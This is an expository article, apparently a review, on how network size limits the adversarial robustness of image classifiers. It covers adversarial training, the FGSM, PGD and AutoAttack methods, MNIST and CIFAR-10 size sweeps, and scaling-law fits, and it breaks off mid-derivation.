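# Model capacity as a limit on adversarial robustness in small neural networks

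## Adversarial training, white-box attackers and what "capacity" means

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all good ones are neural networks, whose numerical weights a training algorithm adjusts on labelled examples. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when someone has deliberately altered the picture by an amount too small for a person to care about. Ordinary training gives a network almost none of it. Other training methods give some, and researchers have found since 2017 that these methods work much better on large networks than on small ones. If this is true, it is a problem for classifiers that have to fit on a phone. Researchers have not fully settled whether size itself is the obstacle or something that tends to come with size.

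### The panda and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that it looks the same, but a model misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint it. GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, correctly labelled a picture of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted the picture's colour values by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, about one step of the 256 that an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks identical to the original, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon".

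Studying such attacks requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. An image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds a change δ to it. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. Under a perturbation budget of ε in this norm, the attacker may change every number, but none by more than ε. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072, and the usual budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The norm only roughly reflects what people notice, but it is easy to compute and everyone can use the same one.

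Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack alters the images within a stated budget.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss measures how badly the network does on image x with true label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this problem:

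minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. This form is attractive because a low loss under the worst permitted change would guarantee that no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever its method.

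Nobody can solve either half of this problem exactly for a deep network. In practice, adversarial training alternates between them. For each batch of images, the trainer runs an attack against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is the right one for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for modern networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. With a seven-step attack, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

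### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes one move. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed. This gives d numbers, one for each colour value, stating how quickly the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

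x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and at ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99%. A deep network is not linear, so the worst direction at x may not be the worst some distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every value by a step α along the sign of the gradient, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and recomputes the gradient at the new point. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Under that budget, a pixel with brightness 100 out of 255 may range from 92 to 108. Starting at 103, it might go to 105, then 107, then 109, which the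 projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient there has changed sign, the next step takes it down to 106, a correction FGSM cannot make because it computes the gradient only once.

Measured robustness depends on the attack. That network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all with the same budget. An attack that fails on an image does not show that the image is safe, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Training against a weak attack can also fail, as Mądry and colleagues found at large budgets, where networks trained on FGSM examples fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

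They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks like theirs, but badly for some other defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to PGD's fixed step size, which is often chosen poorly, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

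Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the output scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

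An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% robust accuracy against the first attack alone and 0.00% against all four.

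Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. A difference of a few points between a small and a large network means little if the experimenter used FGSM or a short PGD run, since changing the attack can shift the results by more than that.

### Why a phone app should expect a white-box attacker

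FGSM, PGD and three of the four parts of AutoAttack need the network's gradients, so they assume a white-box attacker, who has the weights. This may be too pessimistic for a classifier on a company's server, but it is the sensible default for one inside an app, because everyone who installs the app gets a copy of the weights. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of on-device AI security, treats attacks that use the model file as often more practical than the alternatives, since attackers can work on their own copy. Developers also tend to ship the same model to all users, so, as *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out, a single compromised device exposes every other device running the same app.

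The software that runs models on phones usually cannot compute gradients, but this gives limited protection because attackers can restore that ability. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), attacks that used restored gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks built on a similar substitute model, and needed changes to the input a hundred times smaller.

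The threat is limited because an attacker still has to get the altered picture into the victim's app, and as Huang and colleagues stress, the owner of a phone normally decides what its camera captures. This limit does not apply when the owner is the attacker, for instance someone trying to get past an identity check or a content filter on their own device.

### Measures of capacity

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent as its weights vary. No one can measure this directly for a deep network, so researchers use proxies. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of channels (separate feature maps) in each layer. The parameter count p is the total number of weights. Inference operations are the multiplications and additions needed to classify one image.

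The proxies for capacity do not grow in proportion to one another. A convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 filter has 9 × (input channels) × (output channels) weights. With 160 input and 160 output channels that is 230,400, and with 320 of each it is 921,600. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the parameter count p, while doubling the depth only doubles it. The operation count also depends on the image size, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

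Networks of equal capacity can differ in robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared a 46-layer network with a wider 28-layer one that took about as long to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher with additional training data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found deep, narrow networks more robust than wide, shallow ones at the same operation count. These differences are minor, but they are a reason to read "capacity" in any paper as the particular proxy that the experimenters varied.

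Four networks serve as reference points. MobileNetV2 is designed for phones, and ResNet-18 is a small general-purpose network. The other two are WideResNets, which robustness researchers favour. Their names give depth and then width, so WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the channels of the basic version. The counts are for the CIFAR-10 versions.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Relative to MobileNetV2 | Storage at 4 bytes per parameter |
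|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 | 1 | 9 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 4.9 | 45 MB |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 | 20 | 185 MB |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 116 | 1,068 MB |

The counts for the two smaller networks come from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), and *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) gives the same figure for ResNet-18. Those for the WideResNets come from Huang, Lu and colleagues, who also report that inference takes 6.66 and 38.8 billion operations per image. Operation counts from different papers are risky to compare because some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and others as two. Parameter counts do not have this problem, and the comparisons below mainly use them.

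### Margin and the Lipschitz constant

The theorems about network size rely on a geometric view of robustness. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in its input, so a function with a low K is smooth. The margin of a classifier on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is m, and the margin as a function of the image has Lipschitz constant K in the ℓ∞ norm, then no change to the image smaller than m/K can alter the label.

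A linear classifier with two classes on CIFAR-10-sized images computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values, and the sign of the sum decides the label. The worst change of size ε moves every value by ε in the direction that pushes the sum towards the other label. This changes the sum by Kε, where K is the sum of the weight sizes. If every weight has size 0.01, K is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7, and an image with margin 0.5 is safe up to 0.5/30.7 = 0.016, or about 4/255. The standard budget of 8/255 is enough to flip its label. If the weights have size 0.005 and the margin is still 0.5, K is 15.4 and the image is safe up to 0.033, just above 8/255.

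Halving all the weights of the first classifier would not help, because its margin would halve too. A robust classifier has to keep its classes apart while its output changes less steeply between them. Adversarial training encourages this because, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for linear classifiers of this kind, it amounts to subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights from every margin before computing the loss.

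For a linear classifier, the bound m/K is exact, apart from the limits of the pixel range. For a deep network, it guarantees that no smaller change to the image can alter the prediction, but a small m/K does not prove that an attack exists. K is the function's steepest slope anywhere, and the function may be much flatter near a given image. The norm also matters. The theorem that smooth fitting takes very many parameters uses Euclidean length, and a change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

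### Three ways size could limit robustness

A small network can have poor robust accuracy after adversarial training for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

A small network may be unable to represent any classifier that is both accurate and robust. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that a straight line separates. With a box of radius ε around each point, the line cuts through some of the boxes, and only a more crooked boundary separates the two groups of boxes. A network too small to draw that boundary cannot be robust, however well it is trained. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that adversarial training makes matters worse for a model that is too weak to fit its data.

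Training may miss a good setting of the weights even when one exists, which is a limit of optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that, by a classical theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is wide enough, but that the theorem does not address whether training will find the right weights. A failed training run does not show whether the limit is one of representation or optimisation. In the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues, for example, the smallest networks ended up giving every image the same label, which is consistent with either. Establishing a limit of representation takes a proof, whereas a limit of optimisation is established if another training method finds better weights for the same network.

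The network may instead be robust on its training images but not on new ones, which is a limit of generalisation. This is easy to detect as a gap between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a WideResNet with 40 layers and twice the basic width, adversarially trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with budgets up to 4/255. In most cases it reached over 98% robust accuracy on its training images, so it was large enough to fit them under attack. On the smallest subsets, with less than a fiftieth of the data, test accuracy was 20–50%. More data would help there, but it is not obvious that more parameters would.

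Some failures of adversarial robustness cannot be fixed by making the model larger. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are only weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% clean accuracy, but an attacker with a small budget can reverse all of them at once. They proved that on this task any classifier with 99% clean accuracy, whatever its size, has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both clean and attacked inputs.

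## Controlled experiments: the same training at different network sizes

The most direct way to test whether network size affects robustness is to train one kind of network several times with the same data, method and attack, changing only its width or depth. Researchers have run such size sweeps since 2016 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In nearly all of them, larger networks were more robust. But a sweep shows only the robustness that a particular training procedure achieved at each size, a limitation that matters most for small networks that learn nothing at all.

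### Inception v3 at half to twice its width

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the size of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. The largest network was four times as wide as the smallest and had about sixteen times as many weights. At each ρ they trained one network with adversarial training and one without.

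Their training attack took a single step towards the class with the lowest score. They avoided plain FGSM because it uses the true label to build its perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from that perturbation, which they called label leaking. One of their FGSM-trained networks classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 16/255.

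Clean accuracy rose with the width factor ρ in every experiment, so Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness by the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones. Without adversarial training, this ratio peaked at an intermediate width and then fell, but with adversarial training it rose consistently with width and approached 1 for one-step attacks at twice the normal width. Adding two Inception blocks also raised accuracy under a one-step attack, from 73.5% to 75.4% at a maximum perturbation of 2/255 and from 73.9% to 74.4% at 16/255.

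These gains were almost entirely against one-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of normal width with many small steps at 16/255, it classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Under multi-step attacks the ratio still tended to rise with ρ, with some exceptions, but it stayed far below 1. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, which reduced clean accuracy and gave no robustness, and they suggested that this kind of training might need much larger networks to work.

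### Where small MNIST networks collapse

The following year Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work and tested it on networks of different sizes. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. Their smallest network has a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4 filters, and a fully connected hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers, up to sixteen times their starting values, and trained each network at ε = 0.3, a large perturbation limit that is possible only because the digits are nearly black and white.

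The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes. Pooling after each convolutional layer halves the image's height and width, so at scale w the hidden layer has 7 × 7 × 4w = 196w inputs. It has 64w units and therefore 196w × 64w = 12,544w² weights. With 5 × 5 filters, the whole network has 12,744w² + 760w + 10 parameters. The filter size has little effect on this total, since the hidden layer holds more than 90% of the parameters at every scale.

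Mądry and colleagues plotted their MNIST results as curves without listing the values. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke compare these networks with their theorem on smooth fitting. They read the curve as showing that robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at scale 4, then rises slowly to about 95% at scale 16. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) gives exact figures for adversarially trained networks with the same layer sizes. Its figures for scales 2 to 16 come from the C&W attack, which directly reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

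| Scale w | Filters | Hidden units | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 64 | 13,514 | 11.35% in 19 of 21 runs |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 128 | 52,506 | 11.35% |
| 4 | 8, 16 | 256 | 206,954 | 91.42% |
| 8 | 16, 32 | 512 | 821,706 | 93.57% |
| 16 | 32, 64 | 1,024 | 3,274,634 | 94.78% |

The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, which makes up 11.35% of the images. A network with this accuracy labels every image "1", and no attack can lower its accuracy because it ignores its input. In the runs at scale 1 that ended this way, clean accuracy was also 11.35%. Such a network is large enough to classify digits, since Mądry and colleagues found that networks that collapse under PGD training become accurate classifiers under ordinary training.

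Going from scale 2 to scale 4 quadrupled the parameters and added 80 percentage points of robust accuracy, while the next sixteenfold increase in parameters added a little over 3.

### Why a constant answer can have the lowest loss

A network that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10 has a loss of −ln(1/10) = ln 10, or about 2.303, on every image, clean or attacked. Adversarial training minimises the average loss under attack, so a classifier that uses its input is an improvement only if its average loss under attack is below 2.303. A weak classifier can have a higher loss than this and still be right more often than the constant network.

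The reason is easiest to see with two classes, where the constant answer has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Let m be an image's margin after the worst permitted change, so that the loss on that image is ln(1 + e^−m). This curve never falls below its tangent at m = 0, which means that

ln(1 + e^−m) ≥ ln 2 − m/2

The average loss is therefore at least ln 2 minus half the average worst-case margin. If that average margin is negative, the constant answer has a lower loss, ln 2 or about 0.693. For example, a classifier with worst-case margins of 1, 1 and −3 on three images has an average loss of 1.23. Dividing all its scores by ten lowers the loss to 0.71, and larger divisors bring it closer to 0.693. Gradient descent on this loss would therefore shrink the scores towards zero, even though the original classifier withstands the attack on two of the three images.

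*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that adversarial training makes a linear classifier constant once ε is large enough. For some directions in the space of weights, the best scale along that direction is zero. The set of such directions grows with ε, and beyond some finite ε it contains every direction, so the all-zero weights are optimal. The paper illustrates this with a classifier that has a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and a loss of ln(1 + e^(θx)), so the correct θ is negative. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can push x down to 0.4, and a more negative θ still lowers the loss. With ε = 1.2, the attacker can push x to −0.2, and every nonzero θ has a higher loss than θ = 0.

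The theorem does not extend to deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. It is still relevant because deep networks start training close to a constant answer. For randomly chosen weights on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at ε = 8/255. Both are close to ln 10, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. Training has to move the weights away from this starting region, and attacks make this harder. In the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18, larger attack budgets gave smaller gradients, the weights moved less, and the training error fell more slowly.

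Narrow networks are also more likely to have a whole layer stop working during adversarial training. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is dead, and adversarial training tends to produce dead units because an attacker cannot change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, later layers receive no information about the image and earlier layers receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. If, for illustration, each unit died independently with probability one half, a layer of 2 filters would die entirely one time in four, and a layer of 32 about once in four billion.

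### Testing whether the collapse is a limit of representation

There are good reasons to think that some setting of their weights would make the collapsed networks robust, at least on MNIST. If no such setting existed, no change to the training method would help them.

In the first layer of their largest MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues found filters that threshold the input, turning each pixel into something close to black or white. Two filters are enough for this, and the smallest network in the sweep has exactly two in its first layer. Let one output a·max(0, x − 0.3) and the other a·max(0, x − 0.7), where x is the pixel's brightness and a is any positive constant. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, where both outputs are zero. The attacker can lower a white pixel to no less than 0.7, and from 0.7 to 1 the difference between the two outputs is always 0.4a.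 If the next layer takes this difference, the attack has no effect on purely black or white pixels. This doesn't prove that the smallest network can classify digits robustly, because an attacker can still change the grey edges of strokes, and the remaining layers have to recognise digits from what is left. But it shows that at least the defensive part of the task fits in a very small network.

*Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* reports 21 adversarial training runs of the 13,514-parameter network, one for each combination of seven ways of choosing the initial weights and three optimisers. Nineteen runs collapsed completely and one reached 19.02% robust accuracy. The remaining run, with uniformly distributed initial weights and the Adam optimiser, reached 70.47% robust and 78.86% clean accuracy. A network of this size can therefore represent a classifier with 70% robust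 accuracy, and the other 20 runs fell short of that because of the training. The experiment does not show whether the network could also match the 91% of the scale-4 network.

Liu and colleagues found a more reliable remedy, which is to raise the budget gradually. In the simplest version, ε in epoch t of a warm-up lasting D epochs is

ε(t) = min(ε_target, ε_max · t/D)

The MNIST experiments used a target of 0.4 and an ε_max of 0.8, so the budget reached its target halfway through the warm-up. Early training is almost ordinary training, which works well for small networks, and by the time the attack is strong, the weights have moved away from the region where the network gives the same answer for every input. With a fixed budget of 0.4, networks at scales 2 and 4 failed to train. With a gradually increasing budget, both trained and were competitive with larger networks. The scale-2 network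 has 52,506 parameters, a quarter of the number at which networks stopped collapsing in the sweep by Mądry and colleagues, and it was trained with a larger budget than theirs.

Gradually raising the perturbation budget helps larger networks much less. At scale 16 it reduced the error under 50-step PGD from 8.58% to 6.69%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it reduced the error under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss from 57.26% to 55.69%. Liu and colleagues also tried gradually raising the learning rate instead of the budget, which sometimes worked well and sometimes failed to converge. The benefit therefore seems to come from the changing budget and not just from a gentle start to training.

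The size below which networks collapse also varies between studies. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports training LeNet-5, a classic small digit classifier, at 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 times its starting size, again using PGD training at ε = 0.3. The networks at 1, 4 and 8 times the starting size collapsed, giving the same answer for every input. The starting network may not be identical to that of Mądry and colleagues, so the multiples need not line up. Still, a threshold that depends on the optimiser, the initial weights and the schedule is poor evidence for a minimum number of parameters.

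*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reports a width sweep whose results don't depend on the strength of an attack. Its method trains on a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss, then certifies images by proving that no change within the budget can alter their label. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, with ε raised from 0.01 over the first 20 epochs, the share of images without a certificate fell from 6.51% at the base width to 4.79% at eight times that width, then rose to 5.27% at sixteen times. In a separate depth sweep, it fell from 5.28% to 4.20%. No network collapsed, though the budget was only a third of that in the PGD experiments. The method can also fail to certify images that are in fact safe, so some of the change with width may come from the bound becoming tighter or looser.

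Pruning large networks has also produced small robust ones, which suggests that good weights exist at sizes where ordinary adversarial training fails to find them. The evidence therefore favours optimisation over representation as the cause of the MNIST collapse. Small networks may still be limited in what they can represent, and the balance between the two causes may differ on harder images.

### A tenfold widening on CIFAR-10

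For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two networks, a simple ResNet and a version with layers ten times wider and roughly a hundred times as many parameters. They trained each network separately on unmodified images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
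| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

In the rows for FGSM training, greater size did not make up for the weak training attack, since PGD reduced both networks to 0.0% accuracy. Both also classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, a sign of label leaking.

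Under PGD training, the wide network's clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher than the simple one's, but its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. A 2.1-point difference between a single pair of networks is weak evidence, since AutoAttack later lowered the wide network's published robust accuracy by 3 points. By the ratio of robust to clean accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues used, the simple network scores 43.7/79.4 = 0.55 and the wide one 45.8/87.3 = 0.52, so the wide network would count as slightly less robust.

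The training loss differs far more. The simple network's loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the right label on attacked training images, and the wide network's loss of 0.0218 to about 98%. Widening the network largely removed the failure to fit these images, but the wide network still classified less than half of the test images correctly under attack. Its robustness generalised poorly, which is why robust accuracy improved so little despite the much lower training loss.

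*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports a similar sequence in its own sweep. As the networks grew, the robust training loss fell first, while the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images stayed large. The gap narrowed gradually, and only at still larger sizes.

### Depth on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied depth on ImageNet, starting from a 152-layer ResNet. They trained on 30-step PGD examples with ε = 16/255 and tested with 2,000 steps, so a weak test attack is unlikely to have inflated their results. But the attack had to push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so their robust accuracies are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

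Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks levelled off at around 200. The adversarially trained networks also gained clean accuracy, reaching 68.7% at 638 layers, 6.1 points above the 152-layer network. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still too shallow to fit attacked images.

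The same paper also tested how batch normalisation affects robustness. Many networks use this method, which rescales each layer's features by the mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, and mixing them in training gave ResNet-152 only 20.9% robust accuracy, compared with 39.2% when it trained on attacked images alone. A small further change, fixing the mean and variance for the last ten epochs as is done at test time, added another 3.0 points, a larger gain than doubling the depth gave.

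Later work broadly agrees that size matters. Bubeck and Sellke cite several further studies, including the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, as finding that larger networks help robust accuracy well beyond what is usual for clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 pair above is weaker evidence for this, since widening added 2.5 points to clean accuracy under ordinary training and 2.1 points to robust accuracy under PGD training.

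### Settings that interact with width

A sweep keeps the training settings fixed, but the best settings may depend on the size of the network. One example involves TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that minimises

clean loss + λ · (change in the network's predictions under attack)

The second term penalizes predictions that change under attack, and λ sets its weight relative to the clean loss. With the usual λ = 6, a wide network such as WideResNet-34-10 ends training with a lower clean loss than a narrower one, but its predictions change more under attack. Width therefore improves robust accuracy only by making the predictions on clean inputs better. A larger λ for wider networks counteracts this. A sweep with one λ for all sizes may therefore understate what wide networks can do, just as a sweep with a fixed ε understates what small ones can do.

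Results also depend on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. Stopping early avoids much of this drop, as experiments from 2020 cited by Bubeck and Sellke confirmed. Two sweeps with identical networks can therefore disagree if one is scored on the final weights and the other on the best weights from any point in training. The difference is likely to be greatest for networks large enough to fit the attacked training images almost perfectly, as the wide CIFAR-10 network did, and smallest for those that never fit them.

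## Scaling fits: robustness as a function of model size and data

A size sweep measures robustness only at the sizes trained and leaves out the effect of the amount of data. Data probably matter too, since the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network generalised poorly. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from network size and the amount of data. Researchers can use it to calculate whether extra data would make up for a smaller network and, if so, how much would be needed.

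### Eight networks and up to 100 million images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a scaling law for adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each run used between 5 and 100 million images made by image generators. With rare exceptions the network saw each image once, so the number of training examples n is a count of different images.

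Researchers usually measure how closely generated images match real ones with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the two sets and would be 0 for a perfect generator. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the generator and its number of steps to produce seven datasets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. They trained with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, with λ = 5, and measured the same loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy under this attack tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

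With these settings, one training update takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Across more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, total training compute was within 1% of 7,822 × p × n operations, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training images. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger network and more images.

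### The fitted loss

The fitted formula has three terms:

L(p, n) = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. (Here α is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the PGD step size.) For a perfect generator, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A worse generator increases E and reduces B, so more of the loss remains however many images are added. A and α stay the same, which assumes that network size helps equally whatever the quality of the data.

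Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Reducing the loss by 0.01 therefore raises robustness by about 0.75 percentage points. The size term is 0.158 at 6 million parameters, which lowers robustness by 11.8 points, and 0.061 at 316 million, which lowers it by 4.6 points. Making the network ten times larger shrinks the size term by 42%. The data term has a similar range. With the best generator, going from 5 to 100 million images raises robustness by about 8 points.

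### A plateau near 90%

If p and n both grow without limit, only E remains. For perfect generated data, E is 0.48, which converts to a plateau of 89.8% robust accuracy. For the best generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the remaining loss is about 0.56 and the plateau about 84%. An alternative formula, which lets poor data cause overfitting sooner, has E = 0.52, which gives a plateau of about 87% for perfect data. Even getting close to the plateau is impractical, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

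They suspected that some of the remaining error came from the test itself. AutoAttack had fooled their most robust network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, tried to label the altered versions. The three people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would also be right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

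An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident labeller, chose the original label. By this rule, 727 altered images were invalid, meaning the label no longer fitted the picture. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers picked the same wrong class. One attacked horse, for example, looks like a dog. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

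This is good evidence that 100% is unattainable at 8/255, but the close match between 89.8% and 90.46% may be partly luck. The images were altered to fool one network, and another network would have produced a different set. The three people also made some mistakes on the original pictures, since their accuracy on the altered ones was only about 25% lower. The plateau also moves by three points depending on the choice of formula.

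### A smaller network that beat a larger one

The formula implies that earlier record-setting models were too large for the amount of data they used. The previous best WideResNet, WideResNet-70-16, had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that the best size for the same training compute was about 79 million parameters. A network of that size, WideResNet-82-8, reached 71.59% when they trained it on more images. Its clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%.

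According to the formula, the gain comes from using less compute on network size and more on data. If the larger network trains on 100 million images from the best generator, cutting it to 79 million parameters raises the size term from 0.064 to 0.085. The compute this saves allows training on 338 million images, which lowers the data term from 0.109 to 0.082. The total loss falls slightly, which corresponds to a gain of 0.4 points. The measured gain of 0.9 points comes from a single pair of networks, so it is mainly evidence that the smaller one did no worse.

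This trade is attractive for phones because the developer trains the network once, while every device has to store and run it.

### How much data can replace size

The exchange rate between size and data follows from the formula. With a fixed compute budget, p × n is constant. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition for the best size p* and the best number of images n*:

α · A/p*^α = β · B/n*^β

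At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more images reduce the loss equally, and the size term is β/α times the data term. Now multiply the size by ω_p and the data by ω_n, and require the loss to stay the same:

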